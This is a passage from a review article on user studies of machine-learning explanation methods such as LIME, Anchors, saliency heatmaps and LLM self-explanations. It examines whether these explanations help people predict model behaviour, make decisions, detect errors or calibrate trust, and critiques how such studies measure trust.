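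Biessmann and Refiano also gave the masked photographs to the network and measured its accuracy, a common way to compare heatmaps without participants. This produced no consistent ranking of the three methods. They concluded that machine-only tests don't represent what is useful to people, but the machine test may have measured which pixels the network needs, while the test with participants measured which pixels a person needs.

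### Hase and Bansal's four controls

By 2020, researchers had several positive results that might not have come from people understanding the model better. Hase and Bansal designed their study to exclude other causes of such results. They collected over 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of their networks classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared LIME, Anchors, a prototype method, a "decision boundary" method that edits an input step by step until the model's output changes, and a composite of all four.

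The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. In the learning phase, students studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. In the pre-test, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. In the post-test, they predicted the outputs for the pre-test inputs again.

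The measure of helpfulness was the change in students' prediction accuracy from pre-test to post-test. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an edited input, first without an explanation of its output for the original input and then with one.

The most important control was to keep the explained examples separate from the test items. Chandrasekaran's workers had seen explanations of the same photographs they were asked about. With LIME, this would invalidate the test, because a student who reads a predicted probability of 0.91 for "positive" can give the right answer without understanding the model or getting better at predicting its output for the next review. In the counterfactual test, students do see an explanation next to the test item, but it explains the original input and does not state the output for the edited one.

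The first round, which had no explanations, served as the baseline. A baseline matters because in Chandrasekaran's results, feedback alone had raised knowledge prediction by 30 points.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the test items so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their networks were right on 81% of reviews and 83% of income records, so on an ordinary sample, a student who ignored the model and gave the true answers would have predicted its output equally often. Balancing the items lowers that student's score to 50%.

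Finally, students had to answer every item, because an "I don't know" option favours explanations that apply to only a few cases. Anchors had shown this with its high precision and low coverage.

### What remained after the controls

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points (p = .014, 95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual simulation by 9.53 points (p = .032, interval about 1 to 18). On film reviews, the changes for the five methods ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points, and none were significant. Anchors added 5.0 points on the income data and 1.7 on reviews, but both gains could be due to chance. The composite, which gave students all the explanations together, didn't clearly help either.

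Even the two positive results could be due to chance. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data and then regrouped the responses by the two kinds of test, which makes 20 comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, one of the 20 would still reach p < .05 on average. But the intervals are so wide that some of the methods without a significant result could have real benefits of five or ten points.

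The order of the phases is also a problem, as *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) points out. Every student took the test first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but students also saw the same examples and answered the same questions a second time. A group that completed both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice contributes. Practice probably contributed little, since accuracy hardly changed for several methods, though fatigue could have hidden an effect.

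One of the counterfactual items shows that an explanation can be correct without being helpful. The original sentence called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model classified it as negative. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted this. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the output almost always stays positive when that word is present. The edit removed the word, so the anchor no longer applied and gave students no indication of the new output. LIME listed the three changed words among its five, but with weights too small for anyone to expect the output to flip.

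Students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the system more accurately after explanations they rated highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. A weak link is still possible, but LIME received the highest average rating on both kinds of data even though it added 11 points to accuracy on the income data and only one on film reviews.

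### Heatmaps on examples, not on the test image

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar separation to images. The 64 participants predicted whether a network would report a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples: six where the network had correctly found the animal, three where it had missed it and three where it had reported an animal that was not there. Half of the participants saw an LRP heatmap beside each example, but none saw a heatmap of the test photograph.

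Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1% (p = .045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. Both groups scored lower than a person who answered "yes" every time would have. That person would have scored 71%, because the network's output included the animal for ten of the 14 photographs, counting false alarms.

Participants did badly mainly because they expected the network to be right. They predicted a correct output for 67% of the photographs, but the network was right on only 43%. They predicted 79% of the cases where it found the animal, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses.

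The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 84% of the features they named were things a heatmap can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% without them. The other features were general properties, such as lighting or image quality, which have no particular location but could still cause errors. Participants who correctly noticed that the network used a horse's legs also had no way to tell how much its score would drop if the legs were hidden. This helps explain how people can learn something true from a heatmap and still predict poorly.

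### Useful heatmaps and faithful heatmaps

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers, and avoided the practice problem by giving each worker only one condition. In each of three rounds, workers studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images shown without heatmaps. Six groups saw heatmaps from different methods while studying, and one group saw no explanation. Another group saw maps of visually striking areas, made without the network, to check whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention.

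The measure was a utility score, the accuracy of workers trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of workers trained without them:

Utility-K = P(prediction after K explained examples = model output) / P(prediction after K unexplained examples = model output)

The final score is the area under the curve of these ratios over the three rounds. A score of 1 means no benefit.

On a network that told huskies from wolves by their backgrounds, Grad-CAM scored 1.34, as workers' average accuracy rose from about 62% to 82%. Two other methods also helped significantly. In a second task, workers had to learn how a network distinguishes the leaves of two plant families, which is very difficult for non-experts. Plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of them, scored highest at 1.13. For a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no method scored above 1.00. The maps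 made without the network scored between 0.94 and 1.02, so extra attention doesn't explain the gains.

The scores are only comparable within a task. Workers without explanations were already right about 75% of the time on the leaves, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score on the huskies and wolves. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks, with plain gradient maps among the best on leaves but among the worst on huskies and wolves.

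Colin and colleagues compared the utility scores with a standard measure of faithfulness, meaning how accurately a heatmap reflects what the network uses. The measure, Deletion, removes pixels in the heatmap's order of importance and records how quickly the network's score drops. More faithful heatmaps were not more useful, and on the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were the least useful. Six methods on two tasks provide too few data points to conclude that faithfulness harms usefulness. Still, developers often use such measures to choose between methods, and these results give no reason to expect that the method rated most faithful will help people most.

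Faithfulness did not explain the failure on foxes either, since the heatmaps there were about as faithful as on the other tasks. They were also no more complicated. Colin and colleagues suggest that the problem is that a heatmap shows where the network found its evidence, but not what it found there. To predict how the network tells huskies from wolves, it is enough to know that it uses the snow. But if the heatmaps for both species of fox highlight the ears, a person still doesn't know which shape of ear counts for which species. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the areas they highlighted in the two classes looked more alike. This evidence comes from three tasks that differ in many other ways, so it can't prove the point, but it is a good reason to study what units inside the network respond to.

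### Explanations in words

Language models can describe their own reasons, which should avoid the problem that a heatmap shows only a location. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's answers, using 28 volunteers and GPT-4, a model from 2023. Volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version. They made this prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

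Explanations raised volunteers' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth describe this as a measurable gain, but with 700 predictions in each phase it amounts to 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. The type of change made to the question affected accuracy far more. When the new question replaced a word such as "all" with "some", volunteers were right 82% of the time without explanations. When it reversed an assumption of the old question, they were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them.

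The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they contained information that applied directly to the new question. For example, one volunteer had to predict an answer about school lunches, and the explanation had mentioned a programme that provides them free or at a reduced price to eligible pupils. Explanations did not help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some volunteers switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that did not matter.

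Other recent studies use language models to make the predictions, which is cheaper but tests whether explanations help models rather than people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations improved the accuracy of predictor models by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on which model had written them. Hong and Roth also tried two language models as predictors and found average gains of about 15 points for the stronger and 30 for the weaker. On the items that people had also answered, the model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, so a gain for a predictor model is poor evidence of a gain for people.

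In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test on tools that read a model's hidden activations. They collected unexpected behaviour from realistic prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted from the original conversation whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

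In one condition, the predictor could also look up the most active features from a sparse autoencoder, each with a short description. Neither this nor two tools that describe activations in free text improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever the connection between them. Output from one of the free-text tools explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. An accurate description of what is active inside a model can therefore fail to help its reader predict what the model will do.

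## Helpfulness measured by decisions, error detection and preference

People who use a model need to decide what to do with its output, but they rarely need to predict it, because they can see it. Researchers have therefore also called an explanation helpful when people made better decisions with it, caught more of the model's mistakes, or liked it. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

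### One heatmap, three results

In this example, a network estimates people's ages from photographs. The task comes from a real experiment, but the numbers are invented. The network estimates that a 70-year-old woman is 52, and a heatmap marks the skin around her eyes as the most important area.

Viewers give the heatmap an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, because wrinkles are an obvious clue to someone's age. The experimenters then ask viewers to guess the age themselves. People who see only the photograph guess 62 on average, which is 8 years too low. People who also see the network's guess move towards it, to 56. Those who see both the guess and the heatmap also say 56, so the heatmap has not changed their decisions.

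Finally, viewers judge whether the network's estimate is within ten years of the woman's real age. Half of those without the heatmap correctly say that it is not, but only a third of those with the heatmap do. The heatmap makes a bad estimate look well founded because it shows that the network used the area around the eyes, but not that it interpreted that area incorrectly.

Participants rated this heatmap as helpful, but it did not improve their age guesses, and they did worse on the error test with it. A researcher who collected only one of these measures would miss the other two results.

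### Guessing ages with a network's help

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to each guess the ages of people in about ten photographs. The network's predictions had been more accurate than human guesses from an earlier dataset on half of the photographs, and less accurate on the other half. Participants could therefore do better than the network if they knew when to ignore it.

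The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel as the image changes from blank to the real one. Some participants saw the network's own heatmaps. Others saw heatmaps from a second network trained to rely on background brightness. Another group saw random blobs placed away from the face. These groups all saw the first network's predictions, so only the heatmaps differed.

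| What participants saw | Average error in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) |
| Prediction | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) |
| Prediction and the network's own heatmap | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) |
| Prediction and the background network's heatmap | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) |
| Prediction from an AI called Pat, with a picture of Pat | 8.0 (7.6–8.5) |
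| Range of the network's top three guesses | 8.0 (7.4–8.5) |

The prediction reduced the average error by 1.6 years. The network's own heatmap reduced it by another 0.4 years, which could be chance, and giving the network a name and a face worked just as well. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a difference of one year, but it could have missed a benefit of a few months. The three kinds of heatmap ranked in the expected order, so a small real effect is possible.

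On photographs where people tended to guess well and the network predicted badly, seeing the prediction made people's guesses worse, and adding the network's own heatmap did not prevent this. Of the three best conditions in the table, only the range of guesses did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on these photographs, perhaps because people could see from a wide range that the prediction was uncertain.

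Participants still liked the heatmaps. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, they gave the network's own heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. One participant said the network recognised the face poorly, but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

In Chu and colleagues' study, people given a prediction and a heatmap were two years more accurate than people given neither. Most of that gain came from the prediction, so comparing only these two groups would overstate the heatmap's effect. To separate the effects of prediction and explanation, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, divided 300 Mechanical Turk workers among three conditions: no AI, a prediction, or a prediction with an anchor,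 the kind of rule that Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced.

Half of the workers used census data to judge whether a person had a high income. The others used data from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system for American courts, to judge whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years. After ten practice trials, each worker made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. The models were right on about 84% of the census cases and 69% of the COMPAS cases.

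On the census data, workers with only a prediction and workers with a prediction and an anchor were both significantly more accurate than workers without AI. The two AI conditions did not differ significantly from each other (p = .28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that, without the prediction-only group, it would have been natural but wrong to conclude that the explanations improved decisions. On the COMPAS data, none of the conditions differed significantly. Workers without AI were already right 63.7% of the time, so copying the model on every case would have added only about five percentage points.

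People who combine their own judgement well with a model's should be able to beat the model. Only 14 of the 200 workers with AI did, ten without explanations and four with them. The 2026 study *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found a higher rate in a similar comparison, but also no benefit from explanations. Of the 80 participants who saw only a prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to be persuasive. The analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because a persuasive argument for a wrong prediction makes that prediction harder to reject.

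### Placebo explanations

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested with 796 Mechanical Turk workers whether explanations help people decide which of two models to use. Both models predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the second was less accurate.

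In each of ten trials, workers saw each model's error on an example and bar charts of the features that mattered most to each model. They then chose the model they expected to be more accurate. The bars showed SHAP values, the weights of one of two linear models (ridge or lasso), or random numbers. The random bars were a placebo that looked like an explanation but contained no information. Some workers saw data with 19 features, and others saw a "sparse" version with eight more, most of them categories coded as zeros and ones.

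| Explanation | Overall | 19 features | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With random bars, workers should have chosen correctly about half the time, but on the sparse data they did so 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that workers ignored the bars and chose the model with the smaller error on the example, despite instructions not to. This strategy is right on five of the ten examples with 19 features and six of the ten sparse ones, which matches the placebo scores almost exactly.

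SHAP's 69.5% on the sparse data is almost 20 points above guessing but only about nine points above the placebo of random bars. Ridge weights on the same data scored 13.5 points below random bars, so a real explanation seems to have led workers away from a simple strategy that worked. However, the ridge and lasso groups judged different models as well as different explanations. There were also only ten examples for each version of the data, and accuracy varied more between examples than between most conditions, so a different set of listings could well change the ranking.

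All of these participants were lay workers. In *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*, Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020) had experts work with patient data, which is closer to a real workplace. They recorded the experts' decisions, feature rankings and satisfaction. If experts rank the features as LIME does, LIME's reasons look medically sensible. But Borowski's table lists no comparison group for this study, so it is weak evidence that experts decide better with LIME than with the prediction alone.

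### Meta-analyses of joint decisions

With gains this small, a single experiment can easily miss a real benefit or show a false one by chance. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining many experiments, although averaging over such different tasks creates other problems. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose between options with a correct answer and saw the explanations while deciding. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output.

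The results are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People who had an AI prediction and an explanation did better than people with no AI (g = 0.52, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only slightly better than people who had AI support without explanations (g = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Alufaisan's experiment, the standard deviation of workers' accuracy was about 11 percentage points, so a g of 0.09 would be about one percentage point, or half a decision in 50.

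Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the experiment. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05, which was not significant, in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Explanations that weight features, show similar examples or describe counterfactual changes did not differ significantly from one another, so switching to another type does not look like an easy solution.

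Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that most experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the explanations. They re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten had conditions with such feedback.

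Berger and colleagues used a stricter comparison than Haag, measuring people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than this baseline (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it did better (g = 0.30), but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48) and the estimate rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 without feedback.

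A person who sometimes overrules a very accurate model will usually do worse than the model, with or without an explanation, so the negative figure doesn't mean that explanations made decisions worse. None of the 74 studies tested the same task with and without feedback, so the apparent benefit of feedback comes from comparing different studies. Berger and colleagues say that experiments must settle the question. Feedback isn't always enough, since Alufaisan's workers had it after every decision and still gained no significant benefit from anchors.

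Explanations may also fail because they tell people nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments to estimate how much information about the correct answer an explanation could add to people's own decisions. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations added almost nothing. Most readers can already tell whether a review is positive, so highlighting "wonderful" is unlikely to help them, but they may not know which words are typical of fake reviews.

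Explanations could also help people decide when to delegate a task. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made repeated predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Experts who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and, as a result, delegated more often and more effectively. This explanation described the model as a whole, unlike a heatmap or an anchor, which explains a single output.

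### Guessing what the network got wrong

Even if explanations rarely improve average decisions, they might be useful when the model is wrong. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs that a network had misclassified. Workers saw the correct label, knew that the network had given a different one, and had to pick the network's label from five options. The other four were chosen at random from the network's 1,000 possible labels. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

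Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, produced by three methods. In the first experiment, workers with heatmaps chose correctly 73% of the time and workers without them 81%, but the two groups judged different photographs and most workers were in both groups. In the second experiment, both groups judged the same 200 photographs and no worker was in both groups. The heatmaps again made people less accurate, with 63% correct compared with 73% for workers without them.

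Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the likely cause of the error. The table shows the results of the second experiment and leaves out the six photographs whose official label may have been wrong.

| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
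| It confused two things that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |

The 112 photographs with lookalikes account for nearly all of the overall drop. Workers without heatmaps could solve these by picking the option that most resembled the object, since the other options were random and probably looked nothing like it. Heatmaps may have drawn workers' attention from the whole object to small patches of it. The location of the network's evidence was relevant when the network had used only part of an object or had labelled a different one. Workers did slightly better with heatmaps in these cases, but the gains were not significant.

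Drops of eight and ten points in two separate experiments are strong evidence that the heatmaps distracted workers on this task. However, workers saw five heatmaps at once, which may be more confusing than seeing one. The task also told workers at the start that the network was wrong, so it did not test whether they could notice the error, which is often the difficult part in practice.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

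Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, did test whether people notice errors. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. They tested four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, both produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet, the network from *This Looks Like That*, compares the image with stored image patches, and ProtoTree arranges similar comparisons in a decision tree.

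In the agreement task, workers saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph and had to choose the correct class. The class names were hidden in both tasks so workers could not answer from their own knowledge of birds. The table shows how often workers accepted a prediction in the agreement task and how often they chose correctly in the distinction task, where guessing gives 25%.

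| Method and photographs | Accepted, model right | Accepted, model wrong | Correct choice, model right | Correct choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
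| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, workers accepted 60% of the wrong predictions, a rate not much lower than for correct ones. For BagNet on everyday objects, the two rates were almost the same. In the distinction task, workers chose correctly about 40% of the time overall. With Grad-CAM's heatmaps, they chose the correct bird in 71.2% of cases when the model was right, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is about the same as guessing.

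Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. The studies can't show that the explanations caused these rates, because no group judged predictions without explanations. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because the class names were hidden, so it would have had nothing to base an answer on. But people may expect models to be right anyway, as Alqaraawi's participants did without seeing a heatmap of the photograph in question. The distinction task is better evidence, because expecting models to be right doesn't help participants choose between four options.

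Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such failures. An explanation comes from the model, so it describes what the model does, not what the correct answer is. To find an error, people have to compare the explanation with something they know about the task. For example, a heatmap that highlights the lawn exposes a bad dog classifier only if the viewer knows that the lawn doesn't determine whether an animal is a dog. In their experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers removed the cues that let participants use such knowledge, and when an explanation matched what they already believed.

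By this argument, HIVE was an especially hard test, since few workers know which markings distinguish 200 species of birds. The results for everyday objects suggest that workers' lack of knowledge is not the only problem. When Kim and colleagues told workers what the photograph showed, the workers' accuracy with Grad-CAM and BagNet did not improve, and in most cases it fell slightly.

### What a preference can show

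The same workers still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before workers would choose it over the one they had just used. On average, the workers required 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more for a high-risk use, such as driving a car. Workers who acted on this preference would accept more errors to get explanations that had hardly helped them find any. They may value explanations for other reasons, such as being able to ask why something went wrong.

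Jeyakumar's 2020 study measured only preference, by having participants choose between two explanation methods. Borowski and colleagues coded it as "unclear", like Ramamurthy's, because it only compared methods with each other, which cannot show that either method helps.

Suppose that v(A) and v(B) are the benefits of two explanations and v(0) is the benefit of having none. A vote between A and B depends at most on v(A) − v(B), but A is helpful only if v(A) − v(0) is positive. If both explanations become worse by the same amount, v(A) − v(B) stays the same, so A still wins the vote even if it is now worse than no explanation.

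In Chu's study, people's average error was 8.0 years with the network's own heatmap, 8.7 with a random one and 8.4 with the prediction alone. A vote for the more useful heatmap should therefore favour the network's own. The same would be true if both heatmaps had led to errors two years larger, even though both groups would then have done better with the prediction alone. This also assumes that people vote for the explanation that helps them most, which is doubtful, because the ratings in Hase and Bansal's study did not predict which explanations helped. Adding "no explanation" as a third option would provide a baseline only for what people like.

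Studies that measure performance instead of opinions can also lack a comparison group without explanations. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Ramamurthy, 2020), 30 data scientists used explanations to predict the outputs of a model made of 100 decision trees. Each explanation divided the whole dataset into four groups and summarised the model's behaviour in each. Participants predicted more accurately with MAME, the paper's own method, than with SP-LIME or Two Step. This is a better measure than asking people which explanation they prefer, because predictions can be wrong. But every participant had an explanation, so the result doesn't show how much MAME improved on having none.

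Interviews test whether people can make sense of an explanation at all, which is a more basic question. *Why model why?* (Dieber and Kirrane, 2020) applied LIME to models of tabular data and ran a usability study with people who had never used it. It also assessed LIME against a framework based on an international standard for usability. This kind of study can show that someone misreads a chart, which a designer can then fix, but it does not measure whether the person's decisions improve. Borowski's "partly" for this study therefore means something very different from the "partly" for Alufaisan's, which describes the accuracy of people's decisions.

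## What studies mean by trust and confidence

Borowski and colleagues' table puts confidence and trust in one column, as if they were the same kind of result. It reports that confidence was highest with Guided Backprop in Biessmann and Refiano's study, which measured how sure participants were that a partly hidden face was angry or happy. It also reports that faulty explanations did not lower trust in Chu's study, which measured trust as the number of years between a participant's guess and the network's. A participant can be very sure of an answer while ignoring the model, or copy the model while unsure, so neither result is evidence about the other.

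### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research on trust in machines builds on a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See about trust in automation. The usual definition of trust comes from that paper, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) paraphrases it as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its users in an uncertain situation.

A more exact definition comes from a 2021 paper by Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg. Miller restates it in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). A person trusts a machine to keep a "contract" if the person believes that it will do so and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. A contract is a particular expected behaviour. For example, an air traffic controller could trust a system to calculate possible collisions correctly but not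 to do so within the time limit. The question "Do you trust the AI?" is incomplete because it leaves out the contract. Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose, so on this definition a participant who gets the same payment whatever happens isn't trusting the machine.

A machine is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust in a trustworthy machine is warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness caused that trust. Someone who trusts an accurate model because of its friendly name and face, as with the model called Pat in Chu's experiment, is right only by luck. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way. Trust is calibrated when people trust a model where it is right and distrust it where it is wrong.

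Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a model's advice or letting the model decide. Raees and Papangelis point out that it can differ from trust, since people sometimes have to use a system they do not trust much. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Miller draws a related distinction between perceived trust, which people report in a questionnaire or interview, and demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on the machine. One way to measure demonstrated trust is the "trust fall game", in which participants first watch or use a machine, then choose whether to solve each new problem themselves or hand it over. In the versions Miller recommends, they choose without seeing the machine's answer. Otherwise, they might accept the answer because it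 looked right, which requires no trust in the machine.

### The column recoded

The table below sorts the column's entries by what the researchers recorded.

| Study | Entry for confidence or trust | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | ratings vary widely | confidence in one's own answer |
| Biessmann and Refiano | highest for Guided Backprop | confidence in one's own answer |
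| Alqaraawi and colleagues | similar in all conditions | confidence in one's own answer |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | no increase | confidence in one's own answer |
| Dinu and colleagues | no statement | confidence in one's own choice of model |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | high for Anchors, low otherwise | choice between answering and "I don't know" |
| Chu and colleagues | faulty explanations do not lower trust | agreement with the model |
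| Schmidt and Biessmann | people trust their own judgement, with one exception | agreement with the model, relative to agreement with the truth |
| Kumarakulasinghe and colleagues | fairly high trust and reliance | satisfaction questionnaire, probably with stated trust and reliance |
| Hase and Bansal | ratings do not predict performance | ratings of the explanation |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | adjusting MAME raised trust | no measure of trust listed |
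| The other four studies | – | nothing |

Of the eleven studies with an entry in the column, six recorded how sure people were of their own answers. This count includes Ribeiro's study, where students could decline to answer. Two studies recorded agreement with the model. Only Kumarakulasinghe's seems to have asked people whether they trusted the model, and none had participants choose whether to let the model decide. The column therefore contains very little evidence about trust in Lee and See's sense.

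Hase and Bansal's ratings don't belong in the column because they concern the explanation rather than the model. A student could give the top rating to an explanation that showed the model was terrible. The entry for Ramamurthy's study reports an increase in trust, but the only data listed for the study are participants' decisions.

Ribeiro's entry is hard to reconcile with the results. If confidence means willingness to answer, it was lowest with Anchors. Borowski and colleagues may have meant the students' high precision, but a person can have high precision while being unsure about most cases.

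Participants' confidence in their own answers is worth measuring alongside accuracy, because an explanation that makes people surer but no more accurate may lead them to stop checking answers they should check. Reporting this confidence as trust makes that risk harder to notice.

Researchers in neighbouring fields asked about the model far more often. In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies of AI systems, published between 2015 and 2019, mostly at conferences on human-computer interaction and recommender systems. In 15 of them, researchers measured how trustworthy participants found the model. Seventeen of the studies included explanations, but researchers measured how trustworthy participants found the explanation in only three of those. Someone can trust a model's predictions and still think its explanations are nonsense. Sperrle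 and colleagues were also worried that real explanations and placebos produced similar levels of trust in one study.

### Schmidt and Biessmann's trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann wanted a number that would reveal when people follow a model too closely. They started from their information transfer rate (ITR), which measures how many bits per second people's answers reveal about the model's predictions. They calculated the rate a second time with the true labels in place of the predictions, and divided the first by the second:

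T = ITR(human answers; model predictions) / ITR(human answers; true labels)

The researchers interpret a value above 1 as a bias towards the model, and a value below 1 as a sign that people rely more on their own judgement.

Take the same kind of two-answer task as in the earlier example of the transfer rate. A person agrees with the model in 90% of cases, which again gives 0.531 bits, and with the truth in 80%, which gives 0.278 bits. With an average response time of t seconds,

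T = (0.531 / t) / (0.278 / t) = 0.531 / 0.278 ≈ 1.9

This is well above 1, so it signals over-trust.

Response time cancels out of T, because T is the ratio of two rates that use the same answers and therefore the same average time. At 10 seconds per answer, the rates in the example are 0.0531 and 0.0278 bits per second, and T is 1.9. At 20 seconds, both rates are half as large and T is still 1.9. Schmidt and Biessmann write that T also captures how long people take to decide, and that it should be low if sceptical people hesitate over difficult cases. But hesitation can change T only if it also changes people's answers.

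The next table shows what different values of T can mean if the model is right in 80 of 100 cases. The second row describes the person from the example.

| Behaviour | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Agreement with model | Agreement with truth | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the model | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% | 3.6 |
| Accepts most errors | 75 | 15 | 90% | 80% | 1.9 |
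| Accepts half the errors | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Accepts only right predictions | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 0.28 |

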